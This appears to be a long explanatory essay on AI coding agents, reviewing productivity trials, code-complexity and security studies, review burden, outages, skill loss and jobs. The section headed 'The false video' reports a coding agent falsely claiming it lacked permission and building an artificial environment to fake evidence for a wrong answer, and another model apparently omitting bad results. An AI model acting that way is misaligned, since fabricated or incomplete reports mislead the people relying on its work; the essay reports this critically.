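Programmers who use AI often don't use it on live software. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers were using. Of all respondents, 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions at work, while 48% trusted it when they could easily verify the output.

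## Do programmers get more done with agents?

Programmers probably get more done with agents, but nobody has measured the gain well. In the best experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower in early 2025. A follow-up reported in February 2026 suggested a speed-up but couldn't establish its size, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The most striking figures since then come from AI laboratories, whose staff do unusual work and use far more agent time than most programmers could afford.

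### The slowdown of early 2025

METR published its first trial in July 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, and the trial worked like this:

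1. Each programmer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. For each job, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.
3. The programmer did the job, opened a pull request and made any changes that the reviewer asked for.
4. The programmer reported the time spent, both before and after the review.

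The 246 jobs took two hours each on average. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to pick another tool or none. METR then calculated the change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The jobs took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

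AI had little room to help in this setting. Someone who has worked on a project for five years often knows which line to change before an AI tool has found the right file, and a strict reviewer will send back code that works but doesn't meet their standards. But when Google gave 96 of its engineers a complex task in 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, although the confidence interval was large. The two results can both be right, because the Google engineers used internal tools on a task that the researchers had chosen.

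Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one. Their trial ended about six months before December 2025, and Karpathy says that agents barely worked then. The slowdown is therefore consistent with his view of earlier agents, but the trial can't test whether agents transformed programming after December.

### The 2026 follow-up

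METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported it on 24 February 2026, the day before Karpathy's best-known post. The trial included 57 programmers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. The table shows its results (METR 2026) beside those of the first trial. A negative number means tasks took less time when programmers could use AI.

| Programmers | Trial | Change in time | Confidence interval |
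|---|---|---:|---:|
| 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have gone from slowing the ten returning programmers down to speeding them up by about as much. But both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating how much AI now helps. Much of the data presumably also predates the models that impressed Karpathy.

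The main problem was that programmers kept some of their work out of the trial. Suppose Tom, who maintains the online shop, has ten jobs that would each take him four hours by hand. An agent would save him 12 minutes on each of six jobs and three hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 40 hours to 26.8, or by 33%. If Tom loses the coin toss for a job, he has to do it by hand. He doesn't want to risk that on the four jobs that suit the agent, so he does them outside the trial. The agent would cut the remaining six from 24 hours to 22.8, so the trial finds a saving of only 5%. The coin toss can't correct this, because it applies only to the jobs he submits.

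Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held tasks back in this way. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other programmers declined to take part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, working without AI looks faster than it really is.

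Agents also made it difficult to say how long a task took. If a programmer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and fixes something else during the 40 minutes the agent runs, he could report either 10 minutes or 50. METR doesn't trust its time measurements for programmers who ran several agents at once, as Karpathy did.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This is likely, but the argument assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up, and they judged this badly in the first trial. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a survey answer that programmers believe AI speeds them up, but it doesn't show that they are right. Some people also probably turned the work down because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

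*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, simulates the missing tasks and programmers using deliberately high speed-ups and arrives at an overall speed-up of about 20%. This isn't presented as a best guess, but it suggests that the missing tasks would have to be very different from the ones in the trial for agents to have doubled these programmers' speed.

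METR has considered running shorter, better-paid experiments to persuade people to follow the rules. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Tom would then have no reason to hide his four best jobs, but he might refuse to join.

### The projects that a timed trial leaves out

METR fixed the tasks before each coin toss so that programmers with AI wouldn't appear more productive just because they split the same work into more pieces. But fixed tasks leave out the extra projects that Karpathy stressed in January.

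Suppose Tom works 40 hours a week, and agents don't speed up his usual jobs at all. They do let him build small tools, such as a chart of late deliveries, with one hour of his attention instead of 20 hours of handwork. Each tool is worth as much to the shop as five hours of his usual work, so he would never have built one by hand. One week he builds eight tools and spends the other 32 hours on his usual jobs. His gain depends on what he measures:

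| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Time on his usual jobs | 40 ÷ 40 | None |
| Value of the week's work | (32 + 8 × 5) ÷ 40 | 1.8 times |
| Hours the week's work would have taken by hand | (32 + 8 × 20) ÷ 40 | 4.8 times |

A trial like METR's would find no gain, even though Tom's employer gets nearly twice as much from him. Tom may feel almost five times as fast, but that exaggerates the benefit.

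The gain may also shrink as he runs out of ideas. If only two tools are worth building the following week, the value of his work is 1.2 times what it used to be. A programmer like Karpathy, with years of unbuilt ideas, could gain a lot from agents for a few months and then have a more ordinary year. But some new projects may be worth more than the usual work, and a comparison of hours wouldn't measure that either.

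METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, to try to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on the value of their work. METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked about value in three ways, including how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

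METR had expected a gap like this, since people who have AI take on tasks that it speeds up. It gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Karpathy's camera dashboard may have been similar, if he wouldn't have spent a weekend building it by hand.

The survey is weak evidence about programmers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and more than a third were academics or PhD students. It is better evidence that the same people give very different answers when asked about speed and when asked about value.

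### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

Programmers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. One reason may be that they never see how long the same job would have taken the other way. If an agent fixes the shop's invoices in an hour, Tom has to guess how long he would have taken, and he may guess too high. Instructing an agent can also take less effort than writing code, and it is easy to confuse less effort with less time. In METR's second trial, one programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The comparison describes discomfort, but it doesn't show whether AI saved time.

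Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. They weren't the trial's participants, and they were asked about value rather than speed, so they may have been right, but the trial gives some reason to doubt it. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier mistake may have made them more accurate, or they may have overcorrected for it.

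METR also looked closely at seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. Two had published work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third person's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of the person's output more than its value.

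AI companies have used similar surveys to judge how much their models speed up research. The surveys Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of model use was little help in judging the risk, because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

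All this is a reason to discount what programmers report, but not to ignore it. In the first trial, programmers thought AI had cut a 100-minute job to 80 minutes, when the job actually took 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people who reported a threefold speed-up in 2026 were wrong by the same factor, they were still working twice as fast. The error could be larger or smaller with newer tools, but it would have to be enormous to explain the difference between half an hour and a weekend, so the agent almost certainly saved Karpathy time on his dashboard. His account is less helpful for judging a job that feels 20% faster with an agent, because that job could easily be slower.

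### More code, more merged changes or more value?

The largest increases are in how much work agents do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed Codex data for OpenAI. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The median researcher at OpenAI used Codex and ChatGPT to generate more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

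The increase in tokens shows that people gave agents more and larger jobs, which they are unlikely to have kept doing if the agents had always failed. Even OpenAI's legal staff produced 13 times as many tokens. But failed attempts use tokens too, so a researcher with 50 times as many tokens hasn't necessarily done 50 times as much research.

Counting finished changes is better, though still unreliable. Becker and colleagues cite earlier workplace studies in which AI raised the number of lines, commits or pull requests by 14% to 51%, but they point out that all three can rise without any extra work being done. If Tom would once have added gift wrapping in one pull request, and an agent now splits it into separate requests for the button, the price and the invoice, his count triples even though he has added the same feature.

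Working code may also need more work before a team can merge it. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use as it was, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality. The study tested agents from early 2025, but its finding still explains how a programmer can truthfully report that an agent wrote a feature in ten minutes, while a colleague complains that it took all afternoon to make the feature acceptable.

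A merged change isn't necessarily valuable either. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, wrote about what the growth in Anthropic's code implies for its researchers' productivity. One person replied that their team could now test more product ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. Another reader pointed out that if coding is half of the work and agents make it instant, a team can complete at most twice as many projects, which need only twice as much code. If its code output rises eightfold, the team may be choosing projects that need a lot of code or producing code it doesn't need.

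### What OpenAI measured

Agents have probably had the best chance to raise output at the AI laboratories. Staff there know the tools well, get new models early and can use them almost without regard to cost. OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in March, agents completed an estimated 23% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

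Suppose again that delegating a task takes an hour of instructions and checking, plus the time to do it by hand if the agent fails. At March's success rate, a three-hour task would take an average of 1 + 3 × 0.77 = 3.3 hours, so the researcher would be better off without the agent. At October's rate, which is twice as high, it would take 1 + 3 × 0.54 = 2.6 hours, only 13% less than doing it by hand. The saving would be larger if a failed attempt left something useful behind, or if instructions and checking took only ten minutes.

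OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model. If researchers had delegated only inference code in March, and 39% of their requests had shifted to training-run checks by October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. This is an extreme case, and the agents surely did improve. Choosing suitable tasks is also a skill, and researchers gain from learning it.

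Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7, or about 46 hours of agent time per researcher per day. Jungco warned against treating the August figure as three extra researchers, because it measures how long agents run, including the time they spend going wrong.

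The median OpenAI researcher's daily use would cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but most employers do, and few would spend that much on each programmer. Even if OpenAI's researchers get a lot more done, other programmers can't expect the same gain from an ordinary subscription.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If this means six people with agents can do as much work as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is within the range of METR's survey answers about value, and far below the growth in agent time. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement about research.

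### Did AI speed up Anthropic?

METR instead asked whether a company that used agents heavily was making better products faster. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

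METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their previous rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The rate of model improvement is closer to a measure of value than lines of code are, because Anthropic is trying to make better models.

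The estimate is still uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. There was also no control group, since nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

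Progress at Anthropic sped up from about October 2025, before the change Karpathy describes, but METR thinks other factors probably contributed more than AI assistance late that year. Agents may have begun to work well for individual programmers in December and taken several more months to speed up a whole company.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

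1. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing power). Tripling it through work alone takes nine times as much work, so AI would have to multiply what researchers do by about four to nine.
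3. Easy discoveries come first, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the argument magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, the first two steps give a gain of only about three times. People who got ten times as much done would also presumably give up far more than 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents. OpenAI's respondents may have had weaker agents than Anthropic's staff, or disliked the thought of losing colleagues. Anthropic's staff may well be overestimating their gain, as METR's programmers did in 2025.

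Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of it from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Like the comparison of hours in Tom's case, this measure could overstate the gain if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

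A small experiment from July suggests that agents had taken over the engineering part of the work by then. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test based on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress towards answering either question.

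## What goes wrong with code written by agents?

In January, Karpathy complained that agents bloated code, acted on unchecked assumptions and made subtle conceptual errors. Later studies support much of this. Code became more complex in projects that adopted agents, and strong 2026 models often wrote programs that worked but had security holes. There is less evidence that agents' code needs more rework than people's code, or that it has caused major outages. Newer models generally write more secure code than older ones. Whether they also write simpler code is less clear, because the main studies of complexity stop in November 2025.

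### Complexity and rework

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with 679 similar projects that hadn't. It measured cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is to follow by counting branches and loops, with extra weight for nested ones.

They estimated that agents raised complexity by about 39%. For example, a project's complexity score might rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in the six months after it adopts agents, while a similar project without agents goes from 1,000 to 1,080. The second project shows how much the first would have grown without agents, so the agents' effect is a 39% increase (1,500 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 1.39).

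*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used much the same method on projects that had adopted Cursor. The table gives both sets of results. The warnings come from a program that scans code for likely problems.

| Measure | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |

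The increase in complexity outlasted the increase in speed. Projects that adopted Cursor sped up only for the first two months, and those that added agents to an existing AI editor sped up for a similarly short time. The gains may have faded partly because complex code takes longer to change.

In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was rising faster than in the comparison group two months before the first agent's pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, so their agents were older than the ones that impressed Karpathy. He was still complaining about bloat in January and April 2026, but nobody has repeated the measurement for the newer models.

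Agarwal and colleagues found no clear change in duplicated code. But in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the projects in which agents were the first AI tool and estimated a rise of about 15%.

The study's main question was whether written instructions help. Some projects keep standing instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md. After agents arrived, complexity rose by 27% in projects with such files and by 53% in those without, while warnings rose by 14% and 24% respectively.

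Writing a page of instructions takes little effort, so these results are a good reason to try it, but they don't prove that the page caused the difference. The projects with instructions were more popular and more active, and their teams may have been more careful in general. Some teams may also have written the instructions only after adopting agents. Even with instructions, the rise was 27%, which is large, and Karpathy's own instructions hadn't stopped the bloat either.

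*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked lines of code until somebody changed them, and found that lines written by agents were not changed sooner than lines written by people in the same projects. If agents' code were much worse, programmers might have to rewrite it sooner. But the result doesn't show that the code was good, because people also leave code alone when they haven't yet found its defects.

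The comparison also depends heavily on how researchers make it. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same code from the agent Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner. In one project, programmers had changed 17% of the lines written with a supervised AI tool and 93% of the human lines. In another, they had changed 73% of the AI-assisted lines and 1% of the human lines, though the 73% was based on only 30 lines.

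People made almost nine in ten of the later commits that changed code written by agents. A company that uses agents to write twice as much software should therefore expect its programmers to have more to maintain, at least until agents do more of the maintenance.

### Working code with security holes

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started with 150 real security vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each one and asked agents to write it again, as a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

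Five of the six models wrote working code in about 90% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of the tasks. The others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

One task was to rebuild a service that imports data archives in YAML, a common text format. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, wrote 207 lines and tested them with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi had used a standard YAML reader that lets an uploaded file create program objects of an attacker's choosing. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader. A user importing ordinary files would not have noticed the difference.

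Every task in the benchmark involved a place where a serious mistake was possible, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for most of them, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of agents' code is insecure. Human programmers had also made the mistake in every original project. The benchmark is better evidence that working code can be unsafe than that agents are worse than people.

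The results also support Karpathy's complaint about unchecked assumptions. Agents did best on memory errors, which a check right next to the code in question can prevent, and their code was secure in 34% of those tasks. They did worst when security depended on an unwritten rule, such as which data a web page may reveal, and succeeded in under 1% of those attempts. Karpathy's MenuGen payment bug was similar, since the request included no warning that a customer might use two email addresses.

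Reminding agents about security helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and a fourth gained one. But the reminder did little to make the models follow unwritten rules, so a programmer who knows that customers must never see each other's addresses should probably tell the agent exactly that.

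### Are newer models safer?

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies, not including Anthropic, on short programming tasks. It measured how often each model wrote code that worked but was insecure. For OpenAI's main models, the rate fell from about 30% with GPT-4o in 2024 to about 10% with GPT-5 in 2025. It was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so most of the improvement came before December 2025.

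Every company's newest main model wrote secure, working code more often than its first one. But some old mistakes came back. When a task called for searching a text, earlier models wrote code that looked for the exact words the user typed. Several newer models' code treated those words as a pattern in a more powerful search language, which lets an attacker enter a pattern that keeps the computer busy almost indefinitely. Nearly all the models also wrote code that let attackers forge log entries.

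A well-designed library can prevent mistakes whichever model writes the code. One task involved checking a digital signature, which shows that a message is genuine. In Go, 73% of the working solutions were insecure, mostly because they accepted signatures made with methods they should have refused. In Python, only 4% were insecure, because the library won't run unless the programmer specifies which method to accept.

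Agents can also copy security flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check and one where it didn't. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were secure fell from 91% to 42% when the check was missing from the similar code. All five models did worse, by 35 percentage points on average, including the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

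Agents can spread a mistake quickly. If one page of the online shop doesn't check who is asking for an order, an agent may use it as the template for ten more. Telling the agent to be careful with existing code reduced the effect but didn't remove it. It is safer to fix the first page before asking for the others.

Asking for a separate review also looks promising. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. The researchers tested only vulnerable code, so they didn't measure how often such a review would raise false alarms.

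Companies are also combining AI with mathematical proof. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon system that does this to find bugs in open-source software. Brooker, a vice-president at Amazon, says it finds rare bugs that the most advanced models miss.

### More changes to review

Agents are producing far more pull requests, and someone has to decide what to do with each one. The changes may also be getting longer. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%, which works out to about 30% more added lines per commit (1.77 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.30).

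Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which open-source maintainers merged 84% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. But even a merged pull request can take a lot of work. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research showing that code written with AI needs more rework, which falls mainly on a project's most experienced programmers.

Some reviewers may be responding by reading less. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported reading less code when they worked with AI. This saves time, but if they skip the difficult parts, they lose the protection that review is supposed to provide.

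Open-source projects have started to set rules for contributions made with AI. Sun and colleagues note that the Linux kernel has a formal policy. A policy can make contributors answer for what they submit, but it doesn't give maintainers more time to review it.

Maintainers also receive reports of bugs that don't exist. The programmer Dan Luu's 2026 essay, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes how Dennis Snell, an industry colleague, spent a day sorting through security reports that Anthropic had produced with its Mythos model. Some described real vulnerabilities, but a lot were "AI slop". Luu knew of no false reports from his own work, even though he thought he was using a weaker model, and he credited better checking.

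If 80 of 100 reports are false and each takes an hour to investigate, the maintainers lose two working weeks to false reports. If three agents check every report first, and each wrongly passes 30% of the false ones, only about two false reports get past all three (80 × 0.3³ ≈ 2.2). This assumes the agents' mistakes are unrelated, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Luu got better results by giving the agents different roles, including one whose job was to disagree.

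He also asks agents for something a person can look at, such as a video of the bug, though he has good reason to know that a video isn't enough.

### The false video

In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a user interface bug. He gave it a range of dates, but it named a commit from after that range. It then named other commits that were obviously wrong, and eventually one that looked plausible. When he asked for proof, it said it had written a test and confirmed the result.

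Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission, but offered to record the program in a separate browser setup. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu still had doubts, so he tried both versions by hand, and the bug didn't behave as it did in the video. Codex had built an artificial environment in which the commit appeared to cause the bug.

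This was worse than a subtle conceptual error because the evidence meant to settle the question was false. Luu thinks the model was GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so the case is weak evidence of how often newer models do this. They can still leave out bad news, as Claude Opus 5.5 apparently did when it dropped several states from Karpathy's map in November.

Luu responded by using agents more and testing much more heavily. He had spent about ten years at Centaur, a small company that designed processors. It didn't review code by default and had almost no handwritten tests. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, and most of the tests were new and randomly generated. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

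In the online shop, a programmer could apply the same idea to shipping costs like this:

1. State a rule that must always hold, such as "the website and the invoice charge the same shipping".
2. Write a program that invents orders with random prices, discounts, countries and delivery options.
3. Run thousands of these orders through the shop and report any that break the rule.
4. Fix the bug and keep the failed order as a permanent test.

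If one random order in 10,000 triggers a bug, testing 50,000 random orders will reveal it more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.993). If a fixed set of 100 tests doesn't trigger the bug, rerunning the same tests won't help. A reviewer might not think of the combination that triggers it either.

Luu's argument is strong where people can state a rule. Random tests would probably have caught the shop's $5 invoice. They wouldn't catch an agent that wrongly applied the $50 limit before discounts in both places, because the website and the invoice would match. They also don't detect bloated code. Reviewers can notice both problems, at least if they know what the shop's owner wanted.

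Luu's evidence comes mostly from experience. Centaur had about as many test engineers as designers, and he estimates that it spent 55% of its effort on testing. Few software companies have tried anything comparable. He reports that several people who adopted random testing immediately found bugs, including in web browsers and in the specification for HTML, the language of web pages. These results show that random testing finds mistakes that other methods missed, but not that a typical company could safely stop reviewing code.

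Agents also need help to test code well. Luu finds that the tests they write by default are poor, and a compiler engineer he quotes calls them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Even when he asks for random testing, the models of mid-2026 overlook basic kinds of input. He still relies on people, or on information from the running software, to find the gaps.

### Has agents' code caused outages?

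Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, wrote about a report suggesting that four in five organisations had suffered an outage because of AI code. A large organisation would probably have at least one such outage even if AI code were quite reliable. If it releases 1,000 agent-written changes a year and one in 600 causes an outage, it has an 81% chance of at least one that year. The four-in-five figure doesn't show whether AI code causes more outages than the same number of human changes, which would be the useful comparison.

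The explanations for some of the best-known recent outages don't involve agents' code. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted many other services. Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that Amazon publicly attributed the fault to a timing error in an automated system for managing internet addresses. The system deleted the address of an important database service.

On 13 November 2026, the US aviation regulator grounded all departures for over four hours. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams were also failing that day. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) counts seven organisations with major outages in five days. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved in its outage. It traced the failure to a fix released in July, with a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*,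 Deutscher (2026) also reports technical causes for the outages.

Woodruff believes that people wrote and reviewed all of this software the old way, and worries about what will happen when they review less. Only Microsoft's denial is specific enough to support that belief, and Microsoft sells AI coding tools. Either way, its bug went unnoticed for more than three months, so a company that counts agents' mistakes shortly after release could miss serious ones. Releasing changes to a small share of users first, as Luu suggests, limits the damage from bugs that appear quickly, but might not have caught this one.

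### Losing the ability to write code

Karpathy said in January that he was slowly losing his ability to write code by hand. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Anthropic published the same month, describes an experiment on a related problem, whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete answer. Then everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

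The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted nearly everyone into six patterns:

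| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
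| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Another experiment would have to assign the approach at random to show that asking for explanations protects learning.

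The chatbot was also much less capable than the agents Karpathy uses. In *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic says it expects agents to have a stronger effect. This is plausible because an agent can do the whole task without the programmer seeing an error. Anthropic sells such an agent, so it had little to gain from the prediction.

Karpathy's problem is different, since he learned to program long before he had AI. The quiz results partly support his belief that he could still review code well, because the gap was smallest on questions about reading code. But a reviewer also has to work out why code is wrong, and the AI group did worst on questions that tested this.

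Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Those whose activity suggested that AI was replacing practice tended to improve more slowly. The pattern didn't hold for people who had qualified for elite contests, who may have been using AI to practise more effectively. The researchers inferred AI use from behaviour and couldn't observe it directly.

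For programmers who want to keep learning, Anthropic points to modes in Claude Code that explain the work or leave some of it to the user. The experiment didn't test these modes. They are also slower than ordinary use of an agent, and a junior programmer with a deadline may not feel free to choose them.

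## What does this mean for programmers' jobs?

US employment of programmers was still growing in early 2026, but much more slowly than before 2022, and young people were having trouble getting hired. Employers had started advertising more software jobs again, mostly for experienced people. These trends all began well before December 2025, so the agents that impressed Karpathy can't have started them, though the agents may have strengthened them since.

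### What Karpathy expected

On No Priors, Guo remarked that demand for engineers was still rising and wondered whether this was temporary. Karpathy replied that software had been scarce because it was too expensive, and that people would want far more of it once it was cheap. This is the Jevons paradox, which he illustrated with bank tellers. People had feared that cash machines would put tellers out of work, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. For the same reason, he had "a cautiously optimistic view" of software engineering, according to Versolexis.

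He had also suggested in February that deep technical expertise might become more valuable, because agents multiply what an expert can do. That would help someone who can specify a camera dashboard down to the choice of model more than it would help a recent graduate.

Karpathy limited his optimism to the near future. He found the long run hard to forecast and thought economists should do it. He was gloomier about AI researchers, who he said were automating themselves away. At OpenAI he used to ask his colleagues, "You guys realize if we're successful, we're all out of a job?"

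### A chart of 342 occupations

On Saturday 14 March, six days before the interview came out, Karpathy published the *US Job Market Visualizer*, a chart that he had vibe-coded in two hours. It has a rectangle for each of 342 occupations, sized by the number of people who do that job, and together they cover 143 million US jobs. Users can colour the rectangles by median pay, education, the government's forecast of job growth, or "Digital AI Exposure", a score from 0 to 10 for how much AI will reshape the occupation.

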